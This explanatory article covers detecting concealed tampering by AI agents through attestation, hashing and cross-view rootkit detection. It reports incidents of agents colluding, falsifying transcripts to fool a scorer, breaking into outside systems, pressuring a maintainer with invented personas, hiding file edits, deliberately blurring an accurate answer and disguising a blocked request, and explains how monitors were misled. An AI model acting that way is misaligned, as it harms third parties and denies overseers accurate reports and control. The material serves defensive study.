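# Detecting concealed tampering by AI agents with attestation and integrity measurement

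## What does it mean to tamper with a system and hide it?

Concealed tampering is making an unauthorised change to a computer system and trying to keep anyone from noticing it. Security engineers have long dealt with concealed tampering by human intruders and malicious software, and AI agents could also do it. An agent is an AI model that acts through tools, for example by running commands or editing files, so its ordinary work already gives it access to a machine that somebody may want to protect. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) describes agents as carrying out multi-step tasks with little or no human intervention between steps, and treats tool calls as the main way they affect the world.

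Trusted computing is the branch of computer security that tries to establish what software a machine is running. Its tools include chips that record what a machine loads, signed reports of those records, and checks on software in memory. Whether any of these tools would reveal an agent's tampering depends on which part of the machine the agent changed and on what produced the evidence.

### The layers of a server

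Suppose an agent runs jobs for a company on a server, where it compiles code, converts files and tests software. The model behind the agent may run in another data centre, but its commands run on this server. The company has installed a monitoring program that should write one line to a log for every job, giving the time, the command and the account that started it. The company uses the log only to divide up the electricity bill.

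The monitoring program is a file on disk that the machine copies into memory and runs. It runs under a user account, whose permissions determine which files it can read and write. Someone who controls a program can change what it does, read whatever its account can read, and change whatever its account can write to. If the agent and the monitoring program run under different accounts, controlling the agent's tools gives no direct control of the log.

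The programs run on an operating system, which includes background services, shared code libraries and the tools an administrator uses to list files or running jobs. Root access, meaning full administrative control of the operating system, largely removes the separation between accounts. Whoever has it can usually read everything on the machine, and can stop the monitoring program, replace it or rewrite its log.

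The kernel is the core of the operating system, through which programs reach files, memory and devices. The monitoring program can't observe the server directly, so it gets its list of running jobs from the kernel. Whoever controls the kernel can read every program's memory and decide what each program receives, so even an intact monitoring program may record an incomplete list. Some rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's presence or changes from a system's users and tools, work in the kernel.

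Many servers are virtual machines, simulated computers that share one physical machine. The hypervisor, the software that runs them, sits beneath each virtual machine's kernel. Whoever controls the hypervisor can ordinarily pause a virtual machine and read or alter its memory from outside. Forough and colleagues give the example of a cloud provider that can use its hypervisor access to read a model's weights and a user's data unencrypted, whatever protections the application has. Some newer processors can shield a virtual machine's memory from the hypervisor.

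Firmware is software stored in a device's own memory, where it survives a loss of power. It runs first and starts whatever comes next, so whoever controls it can also choose which hypervisor or kernel runs. NIST, the US standards institute, notes that owners may rarely or never update a device's firmware during its lifetime. OpenPRoT's *Firmware Resiliency* says attackers like firmware because it operates below the operating system, where a lasting change can evade traditional security measures.

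The hardware is the lowest layer. Someone who can open the case can replace a component or attach a new one. An agent that only issues commands cannot do either, though some components have firmware that commands can rewrite.

Whoever controls a layer of a system generally also controls what runs above it, but a layer cannot reliably inspect the ones beneath it. Forough and colleagues make this point about prompt guards, output classifiers and sandboxes. These existing defences for agents all operate within the software stack, so an adversary with enough privilege below them can bypass them.

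### Prevention, evidence and detection

The owner of such a server can have three different goals, which are often all called "security". One is to prevent a change, for example by giving the agent's account no permission to write to the monitoring program's file. Another is to make a change evident, so that it leaves a trace somebody can check afterwards. Anyone with pliers can break the seal on an electricity meter, for example, but the seal stays broken. The third is to find the change, which takes a person or a program that looks at the seal and knows what an unbroken one looks like.

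NIST (2018) makes a similar distinction in its firmware guidelines, which treat protection against unauthorised changes, detection of them and recovery from attacks as separate aims. Detection there includes both producing evidence of a change and checking that evidence. For concealed tampering it is useful to separate the two, because a server can send flawless evidence every night that nobody reads.

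Agents' own logs often neither prevent tampering nor reveal it. Operating systems typically protect their logs with strict file permissions, or with a setting that lets programs add lines but not change old ones. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents keep a simple log file without that level of protection, and a malicious tool can overwrite it. Someone who inspects the file later may find no sign of the change.

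### Hashes, signatures and the trusted computing base

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from data. The widely used SHA-256 function computes a 256-bit hash from a file of practically any length. Changing one letter of the file produces a hash that looks unrelated, and nobody has published a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash as a given one. So the company can store the hash of the approved monitoring program and compare it with a fresh hash of the file on the server. A component's hash is called a measurement when a machine records it as evidence of what it loaded. The hash that the checking party expects is called the reference value.

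If the comparison happens before the program starts, and a mismatch blocks the start, it prevents an altered program from running. A later comparison can only detect the change. Electronic Design's *Secure Tomorrow's Data Centers with Platform Firmware Resiliency* accordingly lists cryptographic validation under protection and hash verification under detection. A match doesn't show that the program works correctly, since the approved version may have a bug, such as one that loses every tenth job.

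Anyone can compute a hash, so a tamperer who can replace both the file and the stored reference value can make them match. Digital signatures partly solve this problem. The signer signs a piece of data with a secret private key and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check that the signature belongs to exactly that data. If the company signs its reference value on a machine that the agent cannot reach, a substitute value will fail the check, provided that the checker has the right public key. But a valid signature shows only which key signed the data, not whether the data is true. If the private key is on the altered server, where the tamperer can use it, the tamperer can sign a false report that passes the check.

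Signatures also depend on mathematics that somebody may break, a risk that became less hypothetical in December 2026. Anthropic (2026), in a joint statement with OpenAI, disclosed that researchers testing unreleased models at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer algorithms meant to withstand quantum computers, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. The US government, in a statement on the National Security Agency (NSA) website, also saw no immediate and widespread threat but urged fast upgrades. Officials have not named the affected algorithms. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects unconfirmed reports that point to elliptic-curve cryptography, which many signature schemes use. Replacing the algorithms may be difficult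 for machines that sign reports about themselves. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) summarises an advisory in which the NSA tells operators of national security systems to inventory their public-key algorithms and triage equipment that they cannot patch. That equipment could well include signing chips soldered to a server's main board.

The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. For the claim "this log lists every job", this includes the monitoring program and its settings, the kernel, the firmware, the hardware, the place where the log is stored, and the hypervisor if there is one. "Trusted" here means only that the claim relies on these parts, whether or not they deserve trust. *RFC 9334*, an internet engineering document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, distinguishes trust, which is a choice one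 makes about another system, from trustworthiness, which is a quality of that system.

A fault anywhere in the base can make the claim false, so a smaller base is better. Recent papers on agents differ in what they include in it. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026), which studies what a compromised agent can do to its own stored state, trusts the kernel, along with monitoring and backup components that run under a separate account from the agent's. *Airlock* (2026), a sandbox design, treats the host's operating system and hypervisor as possibly malicious and possibly colluding with the agent's workload. It trusts only the hardware, the firmware and one protected virtual machine, which keeps the audit log. A changed host kernel would therefore void the first paper's guarantees, while *Airlock* is designed to withstand one. Every design still has to trust something, though.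 *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) assumes that the protective hardware works correctly and that standard cryptography is secure, and its design does not defend against physical attacks.

### Where the evidence comes from

A system that has been tampered with may report false information about itself, including whether it has been altered. Evidence of tampering therefore has to come from something the tamperer does not control.

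A common way of checking machines on a network depends on each machine reporting its state honestly. As Sangster described it in *RFC 5209* (2008), client software on the machine observes the configuration and reports it, and software on the network's side compares the report with a policy. Salowey and Hanna (2012) concede in *RFC 6813* that a machine can lie about its state, a problem they call "lying endpoints". Their remedy is a separate measuring component, in hardware, firmware or especially secure software, whose reports go to the checking server. Everything in between, including the client software, only passes messages along. The messages also need protection so that nobody on the way can forge, delete or replay them unnoticed.

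*An Infrastructure for Faithful Execution of Remote Attestation Protocols* (Petz and Alexander, 2020) uses the example of a virus checker, which is similar to the company's monitoring program. Suppose a second machine asks the server for its virus-checking results. It has little reason to trust the answer alone, because the server could send a false answer, somebody could have altered the checker or its file of virus patterns, or somebody on the network could replay last week's clean answer. A signature and a nonce (a fresh number that the reply must include) let the second machine detect a replay, but an altered checker can still produce a false result that the server signs and sends with the correct nonce.

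So Petz and Alexander add an isolated part of the machine that can read the rest. It measures the operating system, the checker and the pattern file before the checker runs. Measuring the checker immediately before it runs leaves an adversary much less time to alter it. They also extend the protocol to the remote server that supplies the virus patterns, because its state also affects the result.

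Each of these repairs depends on whatever checks the isolated part. Attestation means giving another party, the verifier, signed evidence of a system's state to check. In the layered form that Birkholz and colleagues describe, firmware in read-only memory measures the bootloader, the small program that starts the operating system. The bootloader measures the kernel, and the kernel could then measure applications. Each measurement happens before the next layer starts, and normally no layer makes the claims about itself. Nothing on the machine measures the first layer, so an outside party has to vouch for it. On many machines, a Trusted Platform Module, or TPM, stores such measurements and signs reports of them.

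The more of a system an agent controls, the lower the layer that reliable evidence must come from. If an agent controls only its own account, the kernel's list of files and jobs is good evidence about the monitoring program. If the agent has altered the kernel, that list is useless, but a view from the hypervisor might still help. When the evidence was recorded also matters. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for agents' audit logs, acknowledges that it cannot guarantee the truth of new entries after a full compromise of the host, but it can still detect edits to older ones.

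### Four ways to lose one line

Suppose a job ran on the company's server on Tuesday night, but the log has no entry for it. Four kinds of change could have caused this, and each leaves different evidence.

The simplest form of tampering is changing a program file. An agent might replace the company's approved monitoring program with a version that skips some jobs. The new file's hash differs from the reference value, so comparing the two will show the change if something outside the agent's control computes the hash and holds the reference. Authorised updates also change the hash, so somebody has to keep the reference values current to avoid false alarms.

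If an agent changes the kernel while it is running, every file on disk can still match its expected contents, including the kernel's own file, because the change exists only in memory. A measurement taken at start-up is still an accurate record of what the machine loaded, but it doesn't cover changes made afterward. Evidence of the change has to come from a later inspection of the kernel's memory, performed by something other than that kernel.

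An agent can tamper with data or settings without changing the monitoring program or the kernel that the company approved. For example, it might change the configuration to exclude certain jobs from monitoring, or delete a job's entry from the log after the program has recorded it. The company can compare a settings file that should stay fixed with a reference value, as it would a program, but this doesn't work for a log, which is supposed to change every few minutes. Checking a log requires establishing whether each change was permitted, which a single hash of the current file doesn't show.

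The last case is misuse of valid permissions by unchanged software. For example, a company might allow an agent to pause monitoring during maintenance, and the agent might pause it for an unrelated job. Each program matches its reference value, and the account had permission to issue every command. The pause is unauthorised only because the company granted the permission for another purpose. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* identifies the same problem in agents' stored state, where legitimate and malicious writes come from the same account and go to the same permitted places, so a rule about who may write where cannot separate them. Evidence of misuse would have to include what the agent did and what the permission was for.

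One incident can involve more than one of these. For example, an agent might use valid administrative rights to replace the monitoring program, and a hash check could still detect the altered file.

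## Have AI agents altered systems and tried to hide it?

AI agents have altered systems and tried to hide it, though the clear public cases are few and mostly small. In 2026 developers and evaluators described several incidents in which AI agents made unauthorised changes, and in some of them an agent also tried to hide what it had done. The investigators relied mainly on transcripts, which record an agent's commands, their output and often the reasoning the model wrote before acting.

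### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gives an independent account in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

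OpenAI had been running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs can't be exploited through the specified flaw. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but some with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they could exchange messages through the shared store from which they installed software. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked. Roughly 95% of the attackers ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

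Agents looked into altering their own transcripts to fool the scorer. METR found falsified entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, and all of these entries were small and obvious tests. The agents had concluded from the paper describing ExploitGym that the scorer would read their transcripts to see how they had obtained the flag. They put a good deal of work into deceiving it, but OpenAI had never set up that check.

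METR found much less evidence that agents tried to hide their actions from people. Agents at both companies often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, but only rarely and weakly about keeping humans from noticing. The clearest examples involved Hugging Face. One agent submitted malicious code to a private project under a title that presented it as a diagnostic. No agent tried to alert a human, and METR's search found only three to six that considered it.

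OpenAI gave the investigators the contents of the main message board and transcripts with the models' raw reasoning, which they estimate covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. But they couldn't question the main model or pull data from OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI also set the dates in scope and could redact non-public information, although METR says the report notes every important redaction. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or pieces of words), so the investigators left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but isn't confident that it would have caught them.

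Agents may also have altered the records themselves. By 19 July, according to OpenAI, agents had administrator permissions on the computers that ran the software store, and OpenAI didn't copy the message board until 20 July. METR thinks it unlikely that agents had altered the messages in any important way, partly because the attempts it saw all failed, but it can't rule this out.

Heavy traffic from agents brought down the software store on 4 July, and the outage exposed an earlier round of the same behaviour. OpenAI opened a security investigation the next day. It paused some evaluations, switched to a fresh copy of the store and approved a restart on 7 July. Agents were exchanging messages again by 8 July, and Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. METR did not review the companies' safeguards or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation, so its account doesn't show how either company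 noticed the attack itself.

### Break-ins that the agents did not hide

An agent can do serious harm without trying to hide it. In September Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, and it found no attempt to conceal evidence in any of them. Each model had been told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target, copied user data in bulk and deleted records. Anthropic did not find that it deleted the records to cover its tracks.

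Anthropic discovered the break-ins by reviewing old transcripts. It found the first three in a review of 141,006 evaluation runs and disclosed them on 30 July. That review had left out a batch of runs that also had internet access. Staff came across the batch in August while collecting transcripts for METR, and it contained a fourth incident, from January. That break-in had gone unrecognised for about seven months, although the model had made no effort to hide it. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, first filtering them to 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

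Anthropic was investigating its own models, and one of those models did much of the reading. The company has agreed to give METR wide access for an independent investigation. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude's reasoning kept referring to the internet as a simulation, but it has since revised that view. Researchers later restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript, with stronger hints that its surroundings were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more readily but behaved much as before, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks that the model interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. The finding of no concealment depends largely on the commands in the transcripts, so it is probably more reliable than any finding about what the model believed.

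Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. One type, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed. The model hid nothing, but its mistaken account would have misled the monitor much as a deliberate lie would.

### Hiding changes from people

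The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, found a more direct attempt to mislead a person. In July it was testing seven models on simulated networks, with internet access deliberately on and the developers' misuse filters off. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5's actions occurred in nine of its 43 runs.

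In the worst incident, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. The maintainer refused the code.

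On 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. The agent was using Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, the site that hosted the project. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert, then reviewed them all with automated scans and by hand. The behaviour had begun on 25 July, and AISI acknowledges that monitoring designed for the evaluation could have caught it sooner.

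AISI found no attempt by the agent to break out of the test environment or attack AISI's systems. The agent edited its posts on GitHub, apparently using ordinary features of accounts it had opened itself. This is close to misuse of valid permissions by unchanged software, so checking the programs on AISI's server against their reference values would presumably have found no discrepancies.

In October, AISI published a closer study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, giving invalid grounds. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that doing so would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results. The researchers suggest that such invalid justifications could make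 monitoring harder, and Anthropic's monitor had failed in this way in the PyPI case.

The closest match to concealed tampering comes from Anthropic's internal testing of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, described in the system card it published in April, a report on the model's abilities and safety testing. In fewer than 0.001% of interactions, early versions of the model took actions that they appeared to recognise as disallowed and then tried to conceal them. One found a way to edit files it had no permission to change, then took steps to keep the edits out of the project's change history. Another obtained the exact answer to an estimation question by a prohibited method, and reasoned that its final answer should not be too accurate. In a third case, an automated safeguard blocked the model from running a process with extra privileges. The model acknowledged that the block was appropriate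 but tried to disguise the same request, and the safeguard blocked it again.

A rate of 0.001% is one interaction in 100,000. Anthropic's automated monitoring also found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts from Claude Code, its programming agent, and none in the final version of the model. These rates cover different kinds of use, and Anthropic warns that the rate could be higher where a cover-up is a more obvious option. Even at a rate below one in a million, a service that handled ten million sessions a month could have several clear cover-ups each month.

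For these episodes, Anthropic could also examine the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while producing text. Patterns associated with concealment and avoiding suspicion were active at the relevant moments, even where the written reasoning was ambiguous. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes what may be the file-editing case. The model inserted code that gave it a permission it lacked, then removed the traces and described this as just tidying up. When a tool translated the activations at that step into words, the output called it a cleanup to avoid detection. That output is a model's interpretation, so it supports the suspicion without proving it. Examining activations also requires access to the model's internals, which a customer who rents an agent doesn't normally have.

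Anthropic is fairly confident that the early versions were trying to finish their users' tasks by unwanted means and had no separate hidden goal. AISI similarly describes the deception in its case as a by-product of pursuing the task. If they are right, an agent can start hiding changes without a long-term plan against the system's owner. It may do so just because it has broken a rule and admitting this would interfere with the task.

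### How many cases went unseen?

The known cases don't show how many others went unnoticed, but they give some idea of how reliable the searches are. Anthropic's first review missed one of the four incidents because it didn't cover the right transcripts. The much larger search found all four again, but the models had left these break-ins in plain view, so it may do worse on changes that an agent has tried to hide. METR's automated sweep for falsified transcript entries missed several that the investigators knew about from other evidence, including some by the agent that had started the main message board.

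METR gives a reason to doubt that it missed any large-scale falsification. The tests it found were crude, and it thinks tampering that erases its own traces would be much more advanced. If agents had progressed that far, some intermediate attempts should have been visible, and METR saw none. This is a good argument about hundreds of agents that developed their techniques in stages and posted the results to one another, but it is weaker for a single agent that already has the access it needs. METR also notes that agents got further into OpenAI's infrastructure after its study period ended on 13 July.

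It is hard to say how often this would happen in ordinary work. The OpenAI, AISI and four Claude incidents all took place in cybersecurity tests, where the agents were told to break into something and ran without some or all of the usual safeguards. Anthropic thinks the behaviour in its four incidents is unlikely in normal use. But similar behaviour could be harder to detect there, because the organisations running these tests had detailed transcripts to search, and the company in the earlier example has only one line per job.

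In the accounts that identify what exposed an agent, it was an outage, a traffic alert or a search through transcripts, never attestation. This is only weak evidence against attestation, which can't reveal anything on a machine where nobody has set it up. Several of the actions were also outside what attestation normally measures, because publishing a package or rewriting a post on somebody else's website doesn't change the programs on the agent's own machine. The edits that an early version of Mythos Preview kept out of the change history are a more promising target, because they changed files, and a hash check outside the agent's control could have detected those changes.

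## How did rootkits hide, and how were they found?

Rootkits hide mainly by falsifying the information a system gives its owner, and investigators have usually found them by getting the same information another way. When defenders learned to check one part of a system, rootkit authors tended to move to another, often at a lower level.

### Replaced tools and Tripwire

A Unix administrator who suspects an intruder can list files and running programs with the system's standard tools. An intruder with root access can replace those tools with altered copies that leave out certain entries. The kernel still returns correct data to other programs, so an unaltered tool that does the same job can reveal the missing entries. *Detecting Stealth Software with Strider GhostBuster* (Wang, Beck and colleagues, 2005) mentions an early test that listed the same directory with two different commands and looked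 for discrepancies.

An altered tool also has a different hash. Gene Kim and Eugene Spafford of Purdue University used this fact in Tripwire, a free program they released in November 1992 after repeated break-ins had left administrators struggling to find all the back doors. *The Design and Implementation of Tripwire* (Kim and Spafford, 1993) describes how it works. On a machine the administrator believes to be clean, Tripwire records the hash of each file on a chosen list, along with attributes such as its size and owner. Later it computes the hashes again and reports any added, deleted or changed files.

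Checking a file's attributes isn't enough to detect tampering, because someone with root access can change the contents and keep the same size and date. Short checksums are weak too. A common workstation of the time could find another version of the login program with the same 16-bit checksum in 0.42 seconds, and one with the same 32-bit checksum in four hours. A search by 130 workstations over several weeks found no match for one of Tripwire's 128-bit fingerprints.

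Kim and Spafford recommend keeping the stored fingerprints on read-only media or a closely guarded server, where an intruder can't rewrite them, and running a protected copy of Tripwire. They also avoided relying on other programs on the machine, since an intruder might have replaced those. But Tripwire still reads each file through the running kernel, so a kernel that returns false contents can make it report that nothing has changed.

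A more ordinary problem is that files also change for legitimate reasons. Administrators can set which changes Tripwire reports for each file, for example by allowing a log to grow but not shrink. This would suit the company's job log fairly well, although an agent could still rewrite an old line without shortening the file. By late 1993 Kim and Spafford estimated that several thousand sites were using Tripwire. Administrators had told them of several intruders it had caught, but also of colleagues who had updated systems without telling anyone, and of one failing disk. Tripwire had correctly reported a change in each case, and somebody then had to find the cause.

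### Thompson's compiler

Comparing a system with its past state is only useful if that past state was clean. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, had already explained why this is hard to establish. He described a way to alter a compiler, the program that turns human-readable source code into a program a machine can run.

Thompson's first addition to the compiler checked whether it was compiling the Unix login program and, if so, inserted a back door that made login accept either the user's password or one that Thompson knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed this addition. The second addition checked whether the compiler was compiling a new copy of itself and, if so, inserted both additions into the copy. Thompson could then compile the altered source once, install the result and delete both additions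 from the source. The source code of both programs would then be clean, but every new compiler and login program would still contain the hidden code.

Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects someone who runs untrusted programs, and that tampering gets harder to detect at lower levels, down to processor microcode. *Trusting Trust*, a set of online notes, relays forum comments that when Thompson tried tampering with a compiler, somebody noticed because a bug made it grow by one byte each time it compiled itself. If the story is accurate, the tampering was detected from the compiler's size, not its source code.

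The argument applies to Tripwire, which Kim and Spafford advise administrators to compile on a freshly installed, isolated machine. If that machine's login program came from Thompson's compiler, the back door would be part of the baseline, and every later check would match it. One countermeasure is to rebuild the compiler from its source, starting with an unrelated second compiler, and check whether the final result is identical to the original compiler. The hidden code would escape this check only if the second compiler contained it too.

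### Two views of the same moment

Later rootkits left the standard tools unchanged. Most programs list directories using code from a shared library, a file of common functions that many programs load when they start. A rootkit can put its own library ahead of the real one, intercept requests and remove entries from the results. Every tool still matches its reference value but displays a false list. Integrity checkers can get false results too. *Unmasking the Unseen* (Groenewoud and Sprooten, 2025) describes Linux rootkits that alter the functions for looking up a file, so that hidden files appear not to exist.

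A kernel module is code that the operating system adds to the running kernel, for example to support a new device. A malicious module can edit the answers that every program receives from the kernel, including programs that a library rootkit can't deceive because they don't use the shared libraries. Attackers kept writing library rootkits after kernel rootkits appeared. SucKIT was altering running Linux kernels in 2001, and the library rootkit Azazel appeared in 2014.

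In both cases the rootkit sits somewhere between the program requesting information and the data it needs. Wang and colleagues at Microsoft Research built Strider GhostBuster to request the same information from above and below the rootkit and compare the results, a method they call cross-view comparison.

Suppose the ordinary list of processes (running programs) on the company's server has 50 entries, and a second list, taken from a lower level, has the same 50 plus two more. If both lists describe the same moment, the ordinary list leaves out two running processes. Finding them doesn't require an earlier record of the server or any knowledge of how the rootkit works. A process could also have started between the two scans, so Wang and Beck (2005), in *Fast User-Mode Rootkit Scanner for the Enterprise*, suggest repeating the scans and keeping only the entries that are missing every time.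 But if the rootkit can filter both lists, both will have 50 entries and the comparison will find nothing.

Tripwire, by contrast, compares a system's current state with an earlier one, which Wang and colleagues call a cross-time comparison. If an agent openly replaced the company's monitoring program with one that skips jobs, Tripwire could report the changed file, but GhostBuster would miss it because nothing is hidden. If the agent instead hid a process without changing any file on Tripwire's list, only GhostBuster could reveal it. Cross-view comparison also produces fewer false alarms, since legitimate software often changes files but rarely hides them.

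### The GhostBuster tests

Wang and colleagues tested GhostBuster on ten Windows programs that hid files. Five were rootkits or Trojans, one was a keystroke logger, and four were commercial products for hiding a user's own files. Together they used six techniques. Four altered Windows functions, or the references to them, in the memory of individual programs, and the other two worked in the kernel. GhostBuster found the hidden files in all ten cases.

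The researchers looked for hidden files in two ways. The inside scan, run on the suspect system, compared the list of files Windows normally reports with the disk's Master File Table, an index of everything on the disk. For the outside scan, they restarted the machine from a clean CD, listed the files on the suspect disk, and compared that list with the one Windows had reported from inside. They measured scan times and false alarms on eight machines, and ran similar comparisons for start-up settings and processes.

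| What GhostBuster compared | Time for the inside scan | False alarms inside | Extra time for the outside scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 30 seconds to 7 minutes on seven machines, 38 minutes on the eighth | None | 1.5 to 3 minutes to start from the CD |
| Start-up settings | 18 to 63 seconds | One | Same start from the CD |
| Processes and the code they had loaded | 1 to 5 seconds | None | 15 to 45 seconds to save the contents of memory |

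The slow machine had a fast processor but far more data on its disk. The outside file scans gave a few false alarms because more time passed between the two lists, and Windows and other software wrote logs and temporary files during the restart. Seven machines had two or fewer false alarms, and the eighth had seven, which fell to two after the researchers turned off a service that manages software settings. When they shut down an infected virtual machine and scanned its disk from the host, there were no false alarms because both scans covered exactly the same disk image.

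A more serious weakness of the inside scan is that its low-level reading still happens on the suspect machine. Reading the index directly avoids the functions that these ten programs had altered, but the request still passes through the kernel, where a rootkit with enough privilege could intercept it and return an edited index. Wang and colleagues therefore describe the inside result as an approximation of the truth. The rootkit isn't running during the outside scan, so it can't interfere, but few people will restart a machine every day to look for rootkits they have no reason to suspect.

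None of the ten programs seems to have been designed to defeat GhostBuster, so detecting all ten is better evidence that the method works across hiding techniques than that it would catch an attacker who knew about it. Such an attacker's rootkit might show GhostBuster the true list and other programs a false one, so the researchers made a version that runs its scan inside every other program, including the antivirus scanner. The antivirus scanner will then recognise a known rootkit's files unless they are hidden, in which case GhostBuster will detect the hiding.

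In December 2005 Wang and Beck reported installing a faster scanner on more than 200,000 machines, where it found real infections. It could detect only rootkits that worked outside the kernel. They considered this acceptable because a large support organisation had found that such rootkits made up over 90% of reported cases in companies. But people can report only the rootkits they notice, so kernel rootkits may have been more common than that figure suggests.

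Wang and colleagues also point out that comparing the operating system with a known-good hash would have missed most Windows rootkits of the time. Those rootkits didn't modify the system's files or its code in memory, but added themselves through the same start-up settings that legitimate software uses.

### The Sony BMG rootkit

Many people first heard of rootkits because of music CDs. In October 2005 Mark Russinovich, a Windows specialist, was testing RootkitRevealer, a detection tool that compares high-level and low-level views much as GhostBuster does. It listed hidden files and settings on his own computer, which he traced to copy-protection software from a Sony BMG album (*Inside Sony's Rootkit*, 2005). According to MIT Technology Review's *Inside the Spyware Scandal* (2006), the rootkit was originally meant to hide software that stopped listeners from making more than three copies.

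The software included a driver, roughly the Windows equivalent of a kernel module. The driver intercepted requests to the kernel and removed any files, settings and processes whose names began with a certain prefix from the results. Programs whose own names began with that prefix received the full results, so the copy-protection software could find its own files.

Anyone else could use the prefix. Virus Bulletin's *Throwback Thursday* (2015) dates Russinovich's publication of the discovery to 31 October. Virus writers soon released malware that used Sony's driver to hide, and World of Warcraft players used it to hide programs from the game's anti-cheating system. Russinovich thought that the press had exaggerated the danger from malware, since a virus could bring its own rootkit. A bigger concern was that administrators can't update or remove software that they can't see, so any flaw in it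 would be permanent.

Sony BMG withdrew the CDs. In a complaint, the California Attorney General counted more than 12.6 million discs made in 2005 (*Attorney General Lockyer Announces Settlement with SONY BMG*), but that total covers two kinds of copy-protection software, only one of which contained the rootkit. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) also brought a case. The terms in the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2007) forbid the company to hide such software or give its files misleading names.

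The user had agreed to the installation, although the licence didn't mention that anything would be hidden. The driver had no valid signature, but Windows gave no warning because at the time it checked signatures only on drivers installed through its usual hardware set-up process, which Sony's installer didn't use. The 64-bit versions of Windows blocked this particular way of intercepting the kernel by monitoring the table that the driver had altered and crashing the machine if anything changed it.

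### Edited data and lower layers

Rootkits can also hide things without intercepting any requests. The Windows kernel keeps a list of active processes so it can report them, but it doesn't need the list to run them. The FU rootkit removed a process's entry from this list, and the process kept running. GhostBuster's standard low-level scan read the same edited list, so both lists in the earlier example could have 50 entries. Its advanced mode found the missing processes by reading a different kernel record. A second view is most reliable if it comes from data the hidden process needs to run, because a rootkit that edits that data risks stopping the process.

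Scanning memory from outside is harder than scanning a disk, because memory contents are lost when the machine restarts. Wang and colleagues worked around this by deliberately crashing Windows and examining the copy of memory it saves when it crashes. They warn that a future rootkit could intercept the crash and remove itself from the copy, and they would prefer separate hardware that reads memory directly.

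*Rootkit Detection Using a Cross-View Clean Boot Method* (Flatley, 2013) lists five classes of rootkit in order of privilege, and the three most privileged run below the kernel or start before it. A boot-time rootkit, or bootkit, alters the code that starts the operating system. It can change the kernel as it loads into memory, so the kernel's file on disk may be intact even though the running copy has been altered. A hypervisor rootkit runs beneath the operating system, placing it inside a virtual machine that the owner never set up, and falsifies the hardware that the kernel appears to be running on. A scan within the operating system may then find nothing wrong, because every file and every part of the kernel can be unaltered.

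Starting the machine from a clean disk should deal with both, since the rootkit's code then never runs. This doesn't help against a firmware rootkit, the fifth class, because firmware runs first whichever disk the machine starts from. Wang and colleagues' study excluded code hidden in firmware or in a disk's boot sectors.

Flatley tested a more convenient clean start, booting Linux from a second partition on the same disk. It gave no false alarms but detected only 40.6% of the rootkits. Flatley attributes many of the misses to samples that weren't set up correctly or could detect that they were in a virtual machine. The true rate is probably higher, though the test doesn't show by how much. The method also assumes that the second partition is clean, but software with full control of the first system may be able to alter that partition.

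### Thirty-four Linux rootkits

Servers often run Linux, so more recent work on Linux rootkits is closer to the machines agents use. Groenewoud and Sprooten, of the security company Elastic, analysed 34 of them. Twenty worked in the kernel, 12 were user-level and two used eBPF, a newer kernel facility. All 12 user-level rootkits loaded a malicious shared library ahead of the real ones. They often had to replace dozens of functions (105 in one case) because programs can get the same information in many ways. Most kernel rootkits needed fewer than 20 changes. Both kinds concentrated on the functions that list files, and many kernel rootkits also altered the ones that list network connections.

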